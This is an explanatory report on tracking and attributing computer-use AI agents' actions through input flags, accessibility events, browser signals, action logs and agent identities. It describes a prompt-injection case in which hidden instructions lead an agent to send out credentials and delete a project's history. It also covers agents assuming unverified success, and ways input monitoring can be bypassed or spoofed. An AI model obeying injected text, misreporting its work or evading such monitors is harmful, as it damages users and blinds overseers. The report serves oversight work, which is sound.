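# Tracking what computer-use AI agents do across applications

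## What computer-use agents are and what tracking them must establish

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI). It reads the screen or the structure of a web page and issues clicks, keystrokes and similar actions, so it can work in programs designed for people. Researchers also call these systems GUI agents. Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, restrict the term to systems that carry out actions themselves, which excludes a chatbot that only tells a person which buttons to press.

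Interface automation is older than computer-use agents. *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?* (Feng and Chen, 2026) describes earlier scripting tools, such as Selenium and AppleScript, as tied to predefined workflows and poor at coping with layout changes. In computer-use agents, a model that can interpret images chooses each step as it works. Anthropic announced an early commercial version in 2024 in *Developing a computer use model*, and described it as slow and often error-prone.

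A computer-use agent presses the same buttons as a person and often works inside that person's logged-in session. When it does, the applications it uses tend to record its actions as the person's. Tracking the agent means working out what it did, and on whose instruction, from records that several programs kept, mostly for other purposes.

### The observe-and-act loop

The model at the centre of an agent has no direct connection to the computer. Between the two sits the harness, the program around the model that carries out its requested actions and returns the results to it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the cycle:

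1. A person gives an instruction in ordinary language, for example to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The harness sends it to the model and declares which actions are available. Anthropic's current set has 17, from taking a screenshot to holding down a key.
2. The model requests a screenshot, and the harness captures one and returns it.
3. The model replies with a request for one or more actions, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top.
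4. The harness performs the click on the real or virtual machine and returns a result.
5. The model receives a fresh screenshot and either requests another action or finishes with a written answer.

The last three steps repeat without input from the person until the model stops requesting actions or the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

Tracking must distinguish the actions a model requests from those that are carried out. Claude can request several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the harness runs them in order. If the click fails, the harness should skip the typing and return an error for it, so a log of only the model's requests would list typing that never took place. If the click runs, the harness may return only "OK", which confirms that it issued the click but not how the application responded. The next screenshot or the application's own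 records may show the response. The model's account of its work is weaker evidence than either, since Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result.

All of this traffic passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to keep an action log, a record of instructions, requested actions, screenshots and results. Even a complete log is limited by what the agent observes. In the notation of Sager and colleagues, the computer at time t is in a state s_t, which covers every running process. The agent receives only an observation o_t, perhaps a screenshot of the front window, and in the simplest design chooses its action a_t from that observation and the instruction. A whole run is a trajectory, ((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), …). The log can preserve every term of the trajectory and still miss most of the state, including a download that ran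 behind the front window or a notification that appeared and vanished between two screenshots. Anthropic compared the model's view of the screen to a flipbook for this reason.

### What agents read and how they act

Agents differ in what they observe. Some work from screenshots alone. Others read a web page's HTML, the markup from which a browser draws the page. Still others use the accessibility interface, the operating-system service that describes buttons, fields and text to assistive software and lets it operate them. Many agents combine images with one of these textual descriptions.

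Screenshots have the advantage of being available everywhere. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment covering Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. The environment supports screenshots, accessibility trees or both, but the main experiments used screenshots because accessibility data can be incomplete or missing. According to Sager and colleagues, this is a particular problem on Windows, where applications are built with many different toolkits, some of them old, and often provide poor information to the accessibility service.

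The choice affects how readable the agent's log will be. An entry for a left click at (512, 742) doesn't show which button was clicked. To find out, an investigator needs the screenshot the model used and must know whether the harness shrank it before sending it, because the harness then has to scale the coordinates back up for the real display. An agent that works through page structure can instead target an element such as a form field with the identifier "email-sender". That entry is much easier to read, provided the page's developer labelled the field correctly.

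Nor does a computer-use agent do everything through the interface. The quick-start example in Anthropic's documentation gives the model a command line and a text editor alongside the mouse and keyboard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that clicks and types through one component and runs shell commands through another, inside the same virtual machine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a professional-work test, Agents' Last Exam, in which agents likewise have both the interface and a terminal. A monitor that watched only the pointer and keyboard would miss a file that such an agent copied with a shell command. (Even a plain click can reach an application by several routes, which leave different traces.)

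### Where agents run

Four settings are common, and they differ mainly in how far the agent's activity mixes with a person's.

On a cloud machine, the agent has a computer to itself, usually a virtual one. Anthropic's reference version is separated in the same way, running in a container with a virtual display, a light Linux desktop and programs such as Firefox and LibreOffice. If nobody else uses the machine, almost any interface activity on it comes from the agent. The exception is a handover, in which control of a session passes between a person and an agent, for example when the person takes over to log in.

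A local desktop agent runs on the user's own computer, alongside the user's files and open programs. The user and the agent may take turns using the computer within minutes of each other, and the operating system usually records both their actions under the same user name unless the organisation has given the agent its own account.

An agent can take the form of a browser extension, an add-on to the browser that the person already uses. It works in existing tabs and can act with any logins active there. It normally cannot act outside the browser, so it can work in a web-based spreadsheet but not a desktop one.

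The remaining setting is a browser with a built-in agent. Feng and Chen cite OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, which can compare products and check out for the user. The browser's maker also controls the agent and could in principle mark which clicks were the agent's. The agent's requests still look to websites like those of a logged-in customer.

Agents increasingly operate phones as well. Feng and Chen mention the Doubao AI Phone, which has an agent in its operating system. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports that Google's model can operate browsers, desktops and mobile devices.

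### How much of a task agents complete

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page defines two measures of success for that benchmark, and they give very different impressions of how well an agent performs. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints the agent passes per task.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at XLANG Lab, consists of 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, with some 27 checkpoints each. When it appeared in June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older benchmark whose tasks take people about two minutes. (In 2024 Anthropic's first version had managed 14.9% on OSWorld.)

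Progress since June has been quick. On 23 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort topped the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.33% full completion and a partial score of 77.67%. A second row for the same model and setting showed 31.43% and 68.31%, with no explanation of the difference, so the higher figure deserves some caution. Developers' announcements often lead with partial credit. The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access, so it isn't comparable to a full-completion figure. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI again used a partial-credit measure, this time on Agents' Last Exam, to compare its November model with a rival.

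Performance also varies by platform. Shen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 68.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, their best agent, and 77.3% for people. Frontier models beat the human rate on Linux, but the best agent was 25.6 points below it on macOS and 33.5 points below it on iOS.

The gap between partial and full scores matters to anyone reading the records. The agent in the top leaderboard entry satisfied over three quarters of the checkpoints but finished fewer than half of the tasks. If ordinary work goes at all similarly, many runs will make real changes in several applications without finishing the job. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to lost constraints, missed messages, guessing when the agent should have asked, and skipped verification. It also reports that less than 7% of the agents' effort went into finding and fixing their own mistakes.

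Success rates of this kind also don't show how the agent reached the result. Shen and colleagues score each run as R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the trajectory and s_T the final state, so two runs that end in the same state receive the same score even if their steps differ. An agent could open a confidential file by mistake, close it and still get full marks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scores the steps instead, using more than 2,800 subgoals across some 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this measure and 83.4% on OSWorld, and the failures that Dong identifies across models include misplaced clicks and actions irrelevant to the subgoal. Tracking needs this information about an agent's steps, but for work that has no prepared list of subgoals.

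### Four questions about one upload

Suppose that the activity page of a company's file-sharing service has the entry "Alice uploaded a file", with the name budget.xlsx and the time 14:32. Someone tracking agents has four questions to answer about it:

- What happened?
- Which software caused it?
- Who authorised it?
- Which task did it serve?

The entry may be enough to answer only the first question. It records that a file of that name arrived through a session logged in to the account "Alice", but the service has no direct evidence of who or what was operating that account.

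Alice may have dragged the file into her browser herself, an agent may have pressed the upload button, or a backup program may have sent the file without using the interface. Attribution means establishing which agent or person produced an action, and on whose instruction. The best evidence would be an action log with a matching click and screenshot at 14:32. Without one, an investigator might look for synthetic input, meaning mouse or keyboard events generated by software instead of a physical device, though assistive software generates such events too. Process lineage, the record of which running program started which other program, could show that an agent was running at the time, but not that it made the upload. A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern of typing, scrolling, pointing or timing from which an investigator infers what kind of actor produced it. Such inferences can lead to false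 attribution, which means assigning an action to an agent or person that did not cause it, such as blaming Alice for an agent's upload or the reverse.

Now suppose that the action log records an agent making the upload. Its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts, is probably Alice, though it could be a colleague who set up a job on her computer. It is also possible that nobody authorised the upload, for example because of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a page, file or message as an instruction. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions, and it runs classifiers over screenshots to flag such commands. The Decoder reports that Google offers businesses two optional safeguards for Gemini 3.5 Flash: one stops the task when it detects an injection, and the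 other requires the user to confirm sensitive or irreversible actions. A stored confirmation would be good evidence that Alice approved the upload. If the agent was instead following text hidden in a web page, it made the upload in Alice's session without her authority.

The question about the task is harder because one instruction can lead to actions in many programs. *OSWorld 2.0* includes an expense claim in which the agent follows a PDF tutorial, takes the amount from receipts, traces the order through email and a bank's website, reacts to a new email that arrives partway through, asks the user about an inconsistency and submits the claim in an old reimbursement portal. If Alice had asked for that, uploading a receipt would plainly belong to the task, but uploading budget.xlsx would need explaining. The file-sharing service has no record of the steps that would explain it. Investigators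 can assemble them in a provenance graph, which shows how programs, files, network connections and interface elements affected one another. The graph might connect an email attachment to a saved file and the saved file to the upload. Investigators would still have to infer whether the upload served the expense claim, unless the harness attached the same task identifier to each step as it happened.

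## How clicks, typing and uploads reach an application, and what each leaves behind

An agent can press the upload button in Alice's browser by having the operating system generate a mouse event, using the accessibility interface, sending a command over the browser's debugging connection, running a script in the page, or controlling the whole computer through a remote screen. It can also bypass the button and send the file from a command line. The file-sharing service would probably show much the same entry in every case, but what the computer and browser could have recorded depends on the method. Many of those traces last only a moment unless a program is already capturing them.

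### Synthetic input on Windows

Programs on Windows usually simulate clicks and typing with a function named SendInput. Microsoft's *SendInput function (winuser.h)* describes it as inserting events into the keyboard or mouse stream, and Raymond (2010), in *How do I simulate input without SendInput?*, places it at the bottom of the input system, where the keyboard and mouse drivers also deliver their events. Higher layers of Windows, not SendInput, then work out which window lies under the pointer, and the function returns only the number of events it inserted. A successful call in a harness's log is therefore evidence that a click entered the stream, but not that Alice's browser received it.

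Windows also gives each running program an integrity level, which reflects how much the system trusts it, and a program can inject input only into applications at its own level or below. Microsoft warns that when this rule blocks an attempt, neither the return value nor the error code identifies the rule as the cause. An action log may therefore not show why typing never appeared in the window of a program running as administrator.

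Windows marks synthetic keystrokes. A monitoring program can install a low-level keyboard hook, which receives each keystroke before the application does. Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)* lists five fields in the record the hook receives: a key code, a hardware scan code, a set of flags, a time and extra information. One flag is set if software injected the keystroke, and another if that software was running at a lower integrity level. The injection flag is good evidence that a keystroke is synthetic, but keystrokes from a macro tool or remote-support program carry the same flag as an agent's, and no field identifies the sending program. A harness designed to support monitoring can mark its keystrokes by putting its own number in the extra-information field, although another program could use the same number.

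The receiving application can also ask Windows for the source of the input message it is handling. Windows reports "injected" for input sent through SendInput, unless the sending program declares UIAccess, an attribute that exists for assistive software. Microsoft's definition of "hardware" includes input from programs with UIAccess, so an agent with that attribute would look like a physical keyboard to an application that checked this way. The hook's flag is documented as covering injection from any process, so the two checks could disagree about the same keystroke.

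A cruder method is to place a message such as "the Enter key went down" directly in another program's message queue. Raymond (2025), in *You can’t simulate keyboard input with PostMessage, revisited*, explains that posted messages never pass through the keyboard hook, and that a program that compares posted messages with the hook's input can get out of sync. Some applications act on posted messages anyway, so they respond to keystrokes that the hook doesn't record.

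The flags are also short-lived. Windows can distinguish hardware input from SendInput, for instance when it decides whether input should reset the screen saver (Raymond, 2011), but it doesn't record the distinction in its ordinary event logs. An investigator looking into Alice's upload the next morning will find the flags only if security software was saving them at 14:32. Low-level hooks aren't ideal for capturing them, because Microsoft gives each hook at most a second to respond and recommends a different interface, raw input, for most monitoring.

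### Synthetic input on macOS and Linux

The Mac equivalent of a hook is an event tap, which Apple's *Quartz Event Services* describes as a filter that can observe or alter input before the foreground application gets it. Mac events contain more useful information for an investigator than Windows events do. Apple's *CGEventField* lists fields for the process number, user and group of an event's source, and for the process number of its target. If a tap records a click from process 4127, and the system's process records show that 4127 was the agent, the investigator can link the click to the agent much more directly than with a Windows flag meaning "injected".

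That link is less reliable when an agent's developer wants to hide it. Programs use the same keys to write event fields as to read them, and Apple's documentation lists a function for changing an event's source without stating which values macOS protects. An active tap can also change an event as it passes through. The sender chooses another field, the source state. Apple's *CGEventSourceStateID* advises ordinary programs to use a table of key and button states shared across the login session, device drivers to use the hardware table, and remote-control programs to keep a private one. A private state would be a useful hint, but not proof, that remote-control software was at work.

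Reading these fields requires permission. According to Apple's *tapCreate(tap:place:options:eventsOfInterest:callback:userInfo:)*, a tap receives key events only if it runs as root, the system's administrator account, or if assistive access is enabled on the machine. Only root can place a tap at the point where hardware events enter the window system. The assistive-access rule dates from an early version of macOS. In *Accessibility permission in sandboxed app*, an Apple support engineer says that a tap now needs the Input Monitoring privilege. A company that obtains this privilege to watch for an agent will also receive much of what Alice types herself.

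On Linux, a program can also create a virtual keyboard or mouse and send events through it to other programs and to the kernel, as the Linux kernel documentation's *uinput module* describes. The program chooses the device's name and identifiers, so a virtual keyboard can have the name of a commercial model. An administrator can list the device until the program removes it.

Anthropic's reference environment for Claude uses X11, an older Linux display system. X11 flags events that one program sends directly to another program's window, but not input sent through its testing extension, which common automation tools use by default. A monitor that relied on the flag would miss most automated clicks.

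### Pressing a button without a click

An agent can use the accessibility interface to click a button without a mouse event. Windows has a command called Invoke, which Microsoft defines as carrying out a control's action, such as a button click. A Mac script can identify a button by its place in the interface and click it, as Apple shows with a button in Safari's toolbar. The pointer need not move, and a monitor that watches only mouse and keyboard events doesn't record the action.

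The application's own records may not help either. In older guidance, Apple recommended that an accessibility action run the same methods as a direct press of the control. This makes sense for people using screen readers, but an application that follows the advice will log the agent's press exactly as it logs Alice's.

Windows has a trace specific to this route, an event named Invoked. According to Microsoft, a control should raise it, if possible, after completing its action. A monitor subscribed to such events can record which control was invoked, but the event doesn't identify the program that made the request. Microsoft's *Invoke Control Pattern* warns that an element can drop out of the accessibility tree as soon as a program invokes it, as a button that closes its own dialog presumably would. A monitor that hasn't already fetched the button's name may then be unable to get it. The agent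 also learns little from the call, because the caller cannot determine what happened, when it happened, or whether anything happened at all, according to a comment in Microsoft's source code.

Similarly, an agent can enter text without typing it. Many text fields let a program replace their contents in a single step through an accessibility interface, without keystrokes. An agent can also put text on the clipboard and paste it, in which case a keyboard monitor records the paste shortcut but not the text.

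Agents may well mix these methods within a task. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) presents a tool layer, developed mainly for macOS, that lets existing agents use accessibility actions, synthetic mouse and keyboard events, typed text and the clipboard. The layer first tries an accessibility action if the application offers one, then looks for the target by recognising text on the screen, and falls back on general visual control if neither works. With TACTILE, OpenAI's Codex agent completed 50.0% of the test tasks, up from 41.1%. The gain was about 10 percentage points where applications provided useful accessibility data and under 6 points where they did not. These are early results from one benchmark, but they suggest that developers have a practical reason to move away from simulated clicks, and a monitor built around clicks would then capture less of an agent's work.

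TACTILE partly makes up for this by keeping its own records, which include the candidate targets, the evidence for each, the chosen action and the check made afterwards. An investigator could use these records to tell whether the agent never found a button or pressed it without effect.

### Control from inside the browser

The Chrome DevTools Protocol lets developer tools inspect and control Chrome and related browsers, and agents can use it too. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites Browser Use, an open-source agent framework that works this way. The protocol's mouse and key commands create events inside the browser, so a Windows hook or a Mac event tap doesn't record them. Another command inserts text without any key presses, much as an emoji picker does.

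Web pages have a mark of their own for synthetic events. Under the DOM standard, which defines how pages represent and handle events, every event has a property named isTrusted. It is true when the browser generated the event and false when a script created it and sent it to the page. It's tempting to treat this as a test for human input, but it isn't one:

- A click from the DevTools Protocol counts as trusted, because the browser generates it.
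- So does a click that began with SendInput, since the browser handles it as ordinary input from the operating system.
- A click from a script in the page, including one that a browser extension added, counts as untrusted.

An extension can avoid the last outcome by asking for Chrome's debugger permission, which lets it use the DevTools Protocol. Chrome then shows a notice that the extension is debugging the browser. Alice may see this notice, but the website does not receive it. The W3C's WebDriver standard, for programs that automate browsers, adds a property that web pages can read, navigator.webdriver, which should be true when the browser is automated. This property applies to the whole browser rather than to individual clicks, and whoever runs the agent can often suppress it.

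Only code running in the page can read isTrusted, and it must do so when the event occurs. A site's server receives only the requests that follow, unless the developer has written a script to report more. Kang and colleagues wrote such a script for a test website. It recorded clicks, text input, scrolling and pointer movement with millisecond timestamps, which is enough detail for a behavioural fingerprint. The server separately logged details of each connection.

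A record with clicks but no pointer movement may still be complete. A test page from one study hides a button until the pointer hovers over a panel, to show whether an agent finds the button by moving the pointer or by reading the HTML. An agent that works from page structure may also consider a button far below the visible part of the page, which a screenshot-based agent would have to scroll to see.

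### Shell commands and direct calls

Many agents also use a command line and a text editor, which leave different traces from actions on the screen. A command that copies a file usually starts a new process, and if the computer keeps process records, they can show the command and the program that launched it. A click usually doesn't start a process, so these records are little help in tracing clicks. The text-editor tool changes the file on disk without sending keystrokes or opening a window.

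Some desktop applications also accept instructions from other programs. Raymond gives the example of Microsoft Word, which lets a program manipulate the active document through an object named Application, so paragraphs can appear that nobody typed. Online services offer something similar through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program send requests without loading the website. The service's log may then contain more information than it would for a browser session, because many services record the registered application or access token used for a request. But if the agent uses a token that Alice created for herself, the log may still contain only her name.

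To file a single expense claim, an agent could run a shell command to extract text from the receipts, click through the reimbursement portal and call an API to send the email. To someone with only the interface records, the agent would appear idle for several minutes while it did much of the work.

### Four ways to upload budget.xlsx

In an upload, the web page first gets access to the file, and then the browser sends it. Activity pages tend to combine these two stages into one entry. If a site waits for the user to press a submit button, the time shown could be several minutes after the agent chose the file.

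The file dialog generally leaves the most evidence. The agent presses the upload button, the dialog opens, and the agent types a path or picks the file from a list. Each step can produce an input or accessibility event, and a screenshot taken at the right moment would show the folder. For an ordinary file selection, however, browsers give the page the file's name and contents but not its location on the disk, so the service's record of the upload can't show whether budget.xlsx came from Alice's finance folder or her downloads.

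Drag and drop does not open an upload dialog. The agent presses the mouse button over an icon in the file manager, moves the pointer and releases the button over the page. The input record contains a start point, a path and an end point, and the page receives a drop event with the file. A screenshot from before the drag is usually the only way to tell which of several neighbouring icons the agent picked up.

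An agent can also bypass the file dialog with a DevTools Protocol command that takes a file's path on the computer and assigns that file to the web form's file field. The website cannot easily distinguish the result from a normal selection, but a harness that logs the command will have the full path, which the website does not receive.

Browsers do not let a page script pick a file by its path in this way, but a script can build a file from data it already has and place it in the form. If the agent's script produced the spreadsheet from figures on a web page, budget.xlsx may never have existed on Alice's disk, and a search of her file-access records would find no match for the upload.

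Finally, the agent can send the file without the browser, in a direct network request, for example with a command-line program that has an access token or a copy of the cookie that keeps Alice logged in. The service may record a label for the software that contacted it, but the sender chooses that label and can copy Chrome's. Process records on Alice's computer may show the whole command, including the file's path. A network monitor would normally see only the destination and the amount of data, because encryption hides the file's name and contents.

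An agent can also upload a file by copying it into a folder that a synchronisation program watches. The synchronisation program then makes the network connection, so the agent would not appear in a record of connections by program.

### A screenshot is also an outgoing transfer

All four methods end at the file-sharing service. Data can also leave Alice's computer without any upload, because the agent's model usually runs on its provider's servers. With Claude, each screenshot that the harness returns goes to Anthropic's API as a text-encoded image. Claude typically asks for a screenshot at the end of each batch of actions, and the documentation suggests that the harness attach one if Claude doesn't ask for it. A zoom action also returns an image of part of the screen.

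Each screenshot sent to the provider shows everything visible on the display, such as the figures in an open budget.xlsx or an unrelated chat notification. Each request also contains the conversation so far, so the same screenshot may be sent repeatedly unless the harness removes old ones. Text output from shell commands is sent to the provider in the same way.

Neither the file-sharing service nor the spreadsheet program records any of this. A network log would show encrypted traffic to the provider, which an agent always produces while it works. An investigator needs the harness's copies of the images to find out what they contained. A policy that counts only uploads would miss what may be the largest flow of information off the machine.

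### Where only pixels are available

In a remote desktop session, Alice's computer receives a picture of another computer's screen and sends back pointer positions and keystrokes. Her computer's accessibility interface can describe the window that holds the picture, but usually not the buttons shown in the picture, because those belong to programs on the other machine. Liu and colleagues therefore list remote desktops among the cases where TACTILE relies on visual control.

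Applications that draw their own controls cause the same difficulty on a single computer. Most programs build their windows from standard components, which have a name and a role such as "button". A design tool, a game or a web application that draws on a canvas may paint the whole window itself. Unless its developer supplies a separate description of the controls, the operating system has only the window's pixels. The record of a click then consists of a window title and a position. The investigator depends on the screenshot to identify what was clicked, and one saved a second too late may show a different screen.

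Monitoring the remote machine helps because its own accessibility interface can describe the controls. The flags that mark input as synthetic are less reliable. Remote-control software that calls SendInput will set the Windows flag whether a person or an agent is in control. A virtual machine often has an emulated keyboard and mouse that its operating system treats as hardware, so an agent controlling the machine from outside may leave no sign of synthetic input inside it.

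### Traces by action and route

The table applies when a monitor was recording at the time. Without one, many of the entries in the third column would not exist.

| Action | Route | Visible trace | Missing fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click | Synthetic input on Windows | A mark in the input record that software injected the event | Which program sent it |
| Click | Synthetic input on macOS | Source process number in the event | Whether a program altered the event |
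| Click | Virtual device on Linux | The device, while it exists | Whether its name is genuine |
| Click | Accessibility interface | On Windows, an Invoked event that may identify the control | Which program made the request |
| Click | DevTools Protocol | A trusted event in the page | Any operating-system input event |
| Click | Script in a page or extension | An untrusted event in the page | Which script created it |
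| Click | Remote screen | Position, window title and screen image | The control's name, and whether a person or an agent pressed it |
| Typing | Synthetic keystrokes | Individual keys, with a mark on some systems | On Windows, which program sent them |
| Typing | Clipboard | A paste shortcut and the changed field | The text, unless someone recorded the clipboard or field |
| Typing | Accessibility interface or DevTools text insertion | The changed field | Keystrokes |
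| Editing | Text-editor tool or application object | A changed file or document | Any keyboard or mouse activity |
| Copying a file | Shell command | A new process and its command line | Any window or click |
| Upload | File dialog | Button press, choice of file and service entry | The file's folder, in the service's records |
| Upload | Drag and drop | Pointer path, drop event and service entry | Which icon the agent picked up, without a screenshot |
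| Upload | File set in the form by DevTools command | Path in the harness's log and service entry | Any dialog or selection by mouse |
| Upload | File built by a page script | Service entry | A source file on disk, which may never have existed |
| Upload | Direct network request | Process record, connection and service entry | Any activity in the browser |
| Sending a screenshot | Harness to model provider | Image in the action log and encrypted traffic | Any entry in the application that was on screen |

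## Giving the agent its own identity and keeping its own action log

Most of the traces described so far don't show which program produced them or for whom. A company can supply much of that information in advance by giving the agent its own account, so that other programs record the agent's name instead of Alice's, and by having the harness log every step.

### Alice's account, an agent account or a separate machine

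The simplest arrangement is to run the agent under Alice's account. A program on Windows normally inherits the permissions of the account that started it, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains, and so do the scripts it runs. The agent can open Alice's files and use the websites where she is logged in, and she can take over simply by using the mouse. But the agent's work appears under her name, and usually nothing marks when she took over.

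*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a developer asks an agent named OpenClaw to summarise the issues reported for a software project. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, sending the developer's cloud credentials to an outside address and deleting the project's history. Because the agent acts with the developer's own privileges, the logs contain only a series of tool calls that look legitimate.

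Windows now offers an alternative on the same computer. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview of the agent workspace, where an agent works under its own Windows account, in a separate session with its own desktop, while the user does other things. One stated goal is to let people distinguish an agent's actions from a user's. The preview is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the machine.

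The agent account has fewer permissions than Alice's. It can use applications installed for all users and can access six common folders in her profile, including Documents and Downloads. Later preview builds let her choose whether a particular agent can always use these folders, must ask each time, or can never use them. If she grants access, that is evidence that she let the agent read her documents, but not that she wanted it to upload one.

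With this arrangement, Windows can attribute a change in budget.xlsx to the agent's account. The file-sharing service has no access to that information, so if the agent uploads a file from its workspace using Alice's login, the activity page will still read "Alice uploaded a file".

In October 2026 Microsoft made a broader system generally available. Its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes limits on which files and network destinations an agent can reach. Windows enforces these limits, and the agent cannot change them. Agents that operate graphical programs can use a session container, which has its own account, desktop and clipboard. The lighter process container is meant for jobs such as running generated code. According to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, the system can report which resources a contained program tried to reach,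 but only for process containers on Windows. A computer-use agent in a session container would therefore have a separate account but no such report.

Microsoft also plans to make agents easier to identify when they share a person's session. In *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent stays in the user's session, and Windows can tag its processes and access tokens for attribution. The October announcement promised that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, would soon help distinguish agent activity from user activity, and Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists those controls among the features left for later. Even when they arrive, if the agent clicks in Alice's browser to upload a file, the tag on the agent's process may not be attached to the upload, because the browser is a separate program and makes the upload itself.

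The most complete way to separate an agent from its user is to give it its own machine. Microsoft (2026) argues that agents should have their own secure environments instead of sharing a person's, and it sells such environments through Windows 365 for Agents. The service provides Cloud PCs, which are Windows computers in a data centre. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent checks out a Cloud PC for one task and returns it, and the service resets the machine. Each agent has a user identity in Entra that is separate from any person's, and Microsoft states that everything the agent does after connecting runs under that identity. A file-sharing service that accepts Entra logins could then record "Expenses agent" as the uploader of a file, if someone had given the agent access to the folder.

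Several agents may use one pooled Cloud PC in a day, so an investigator needs the session's start and end times, as well as the machine's name, to identify the agent. The reset will probably remove browser history, downloads and most other local traces, so any that matter must be copied elsewhere first. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) announces a private preview of persistent Cloud PCs for long-running work, which should make this less of a problem.

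Handing control to a user can undo part of the separation between the agent's identity and the user's. Microsoft states that agents on this service never reuse or impersonate a user's credentials. But WWT's *Windows 365 for Agents*, a reseller's blog post, describes how an agent pauses when it lacks a permission the user has, and the user opens its session and types in the credentials so that it can continue. If Alice does this, the application will probably record the agent's next actions as hers, even though the machine is reserved for agents. The log should record when she took control, when she gave it back, and which account she used.

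### Records that name the agent and its principal

An upload by "Expenses agent" raises the opposite problem, because Alice has disappeared from the entry. A delegation record solves this by naming both the agent that acted and the principal it acted for. GitHub, a service on which developers store and review code, keeps one. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists four key fields:

- `action` contains what the agent did, such as creating a pull request (a proposed change to the code).
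- `actor_is_agent` is always true for an agent's events.
- `agent_session_id` links the event to the session that produced it, if there was one.
- `user` contains the person who initiated the event.

If the file-sharing service kept the same fields, an investigator could see that an agent had uploaded budget.xlsx in a session that Alice started, and use the session number to find the action log. GitHub's view goes back 180 days.

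The `user` field doesn't show that the person it names approved the action. All four fields would be the same if text on a web page had tricked Alice's agent into making the upload. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that the user who requests a task, the software that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can all be different. A service can verify which agent contacted it without being able to determine whether the agent had authority for that particular request.

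Surapani and colleagues would record more for each action: the ordered chain of principals, the operation, its target and arguments, the delegated scope, the time and session, and evidence of where the request came from. The scope is especially useful for tracking. If the record showed that Alice had allowed the agent to read receipts and submit one expense claim, an upload of budget.xlsx would be easy to spot as outside that scope. The chain matters when one agent passes work to another, because the last agent's immediate principal may be a program.

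Microsoft's equivalent is spread over several logs. Entra gives each agent an identity created from a template called a blueprint, and sometimes a user account as well. Microsoft records the activity of blueprints, agent identities and these user accounts under its older categories of applications, service principals (the identities that programs use) and users. The `agentType` property shows whether an audit event involved an agent, and `blueprintId` helps an investigator find other agents built from the same blueprint.

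There are some easy ways to miss an agent here:

- A program that reads the audit log through Microsoft Graph, the company's general-purpose API, must send an extra header to receive the value for agents' user accounts. Without it, a monitoring script could overlook the accounts that most resemble people.
- Graph's own activity logs had no such marking in June 2026. Microsoft explained that requests from an agent's user account appeared there as a user's, and that administrators had to match them with the sign-in logs to find out.
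- Blocking an agent may not block everything it does. Companies can write access rules for agent identities, but according to EntraDiff, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, a rule aimed at an agent identity does not cover requests that the agent makes on behalf of a signed-in user. Entra checks the user's permissions instead.

`agentType` also doesn't identify the principal. Microsoft says the person's original prompt is recorded in Agent 365, its system for managing agents, while logins are in Entra, security events in Defender and data access in Purview. It says these systems together attribute every action correctly across the whole chain. That can only be true for work that stays within systems that report to them, and an outside website doesn't.

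The scheme is spreading to other companies' agents. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that agents from about a dozen platforms, including OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, would receive Entra identities. The rollout was due to finish in December. According to Anthropic's documentation, though, the computer use tool isn't available in Claude Managed Agents. A company that builds a computer-use agent on Claude would have to give the agent an identity some other way.

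A 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, an identity-software company, suggests that few organisations have records this complete. Only 28% of respondents said they could trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. This is a rough estimate, because the sample was 285 IT and security professionals and the margin of error would be about five percentage points even if the survey had drawn them at random. The survey also measured what respondents believed about their own organisations rather than testing them on real incidents, and Strata sells products for this problem.

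### Signed requests on the web

Company accounts don't help outside websites identify an agent. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets automated software identify its operator to any site. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one at a known address on its domain. The agent's software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, including at least the destination site's name, along with the signature's start and expiry times. The request carries the signature, an identifier for the key and usually a pointer to the operator's domain. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

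This is much stronger evidence than a software label such as "Chrome". OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses from OpenAI's own machines, began signing its requests this way in 2025.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the parts of the request it covers. If it covers only the site's name and the times, it doesn't protect the page address or the contents of an upload. Someone who intercepted the signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired, unless the site rejected repeated signatures.

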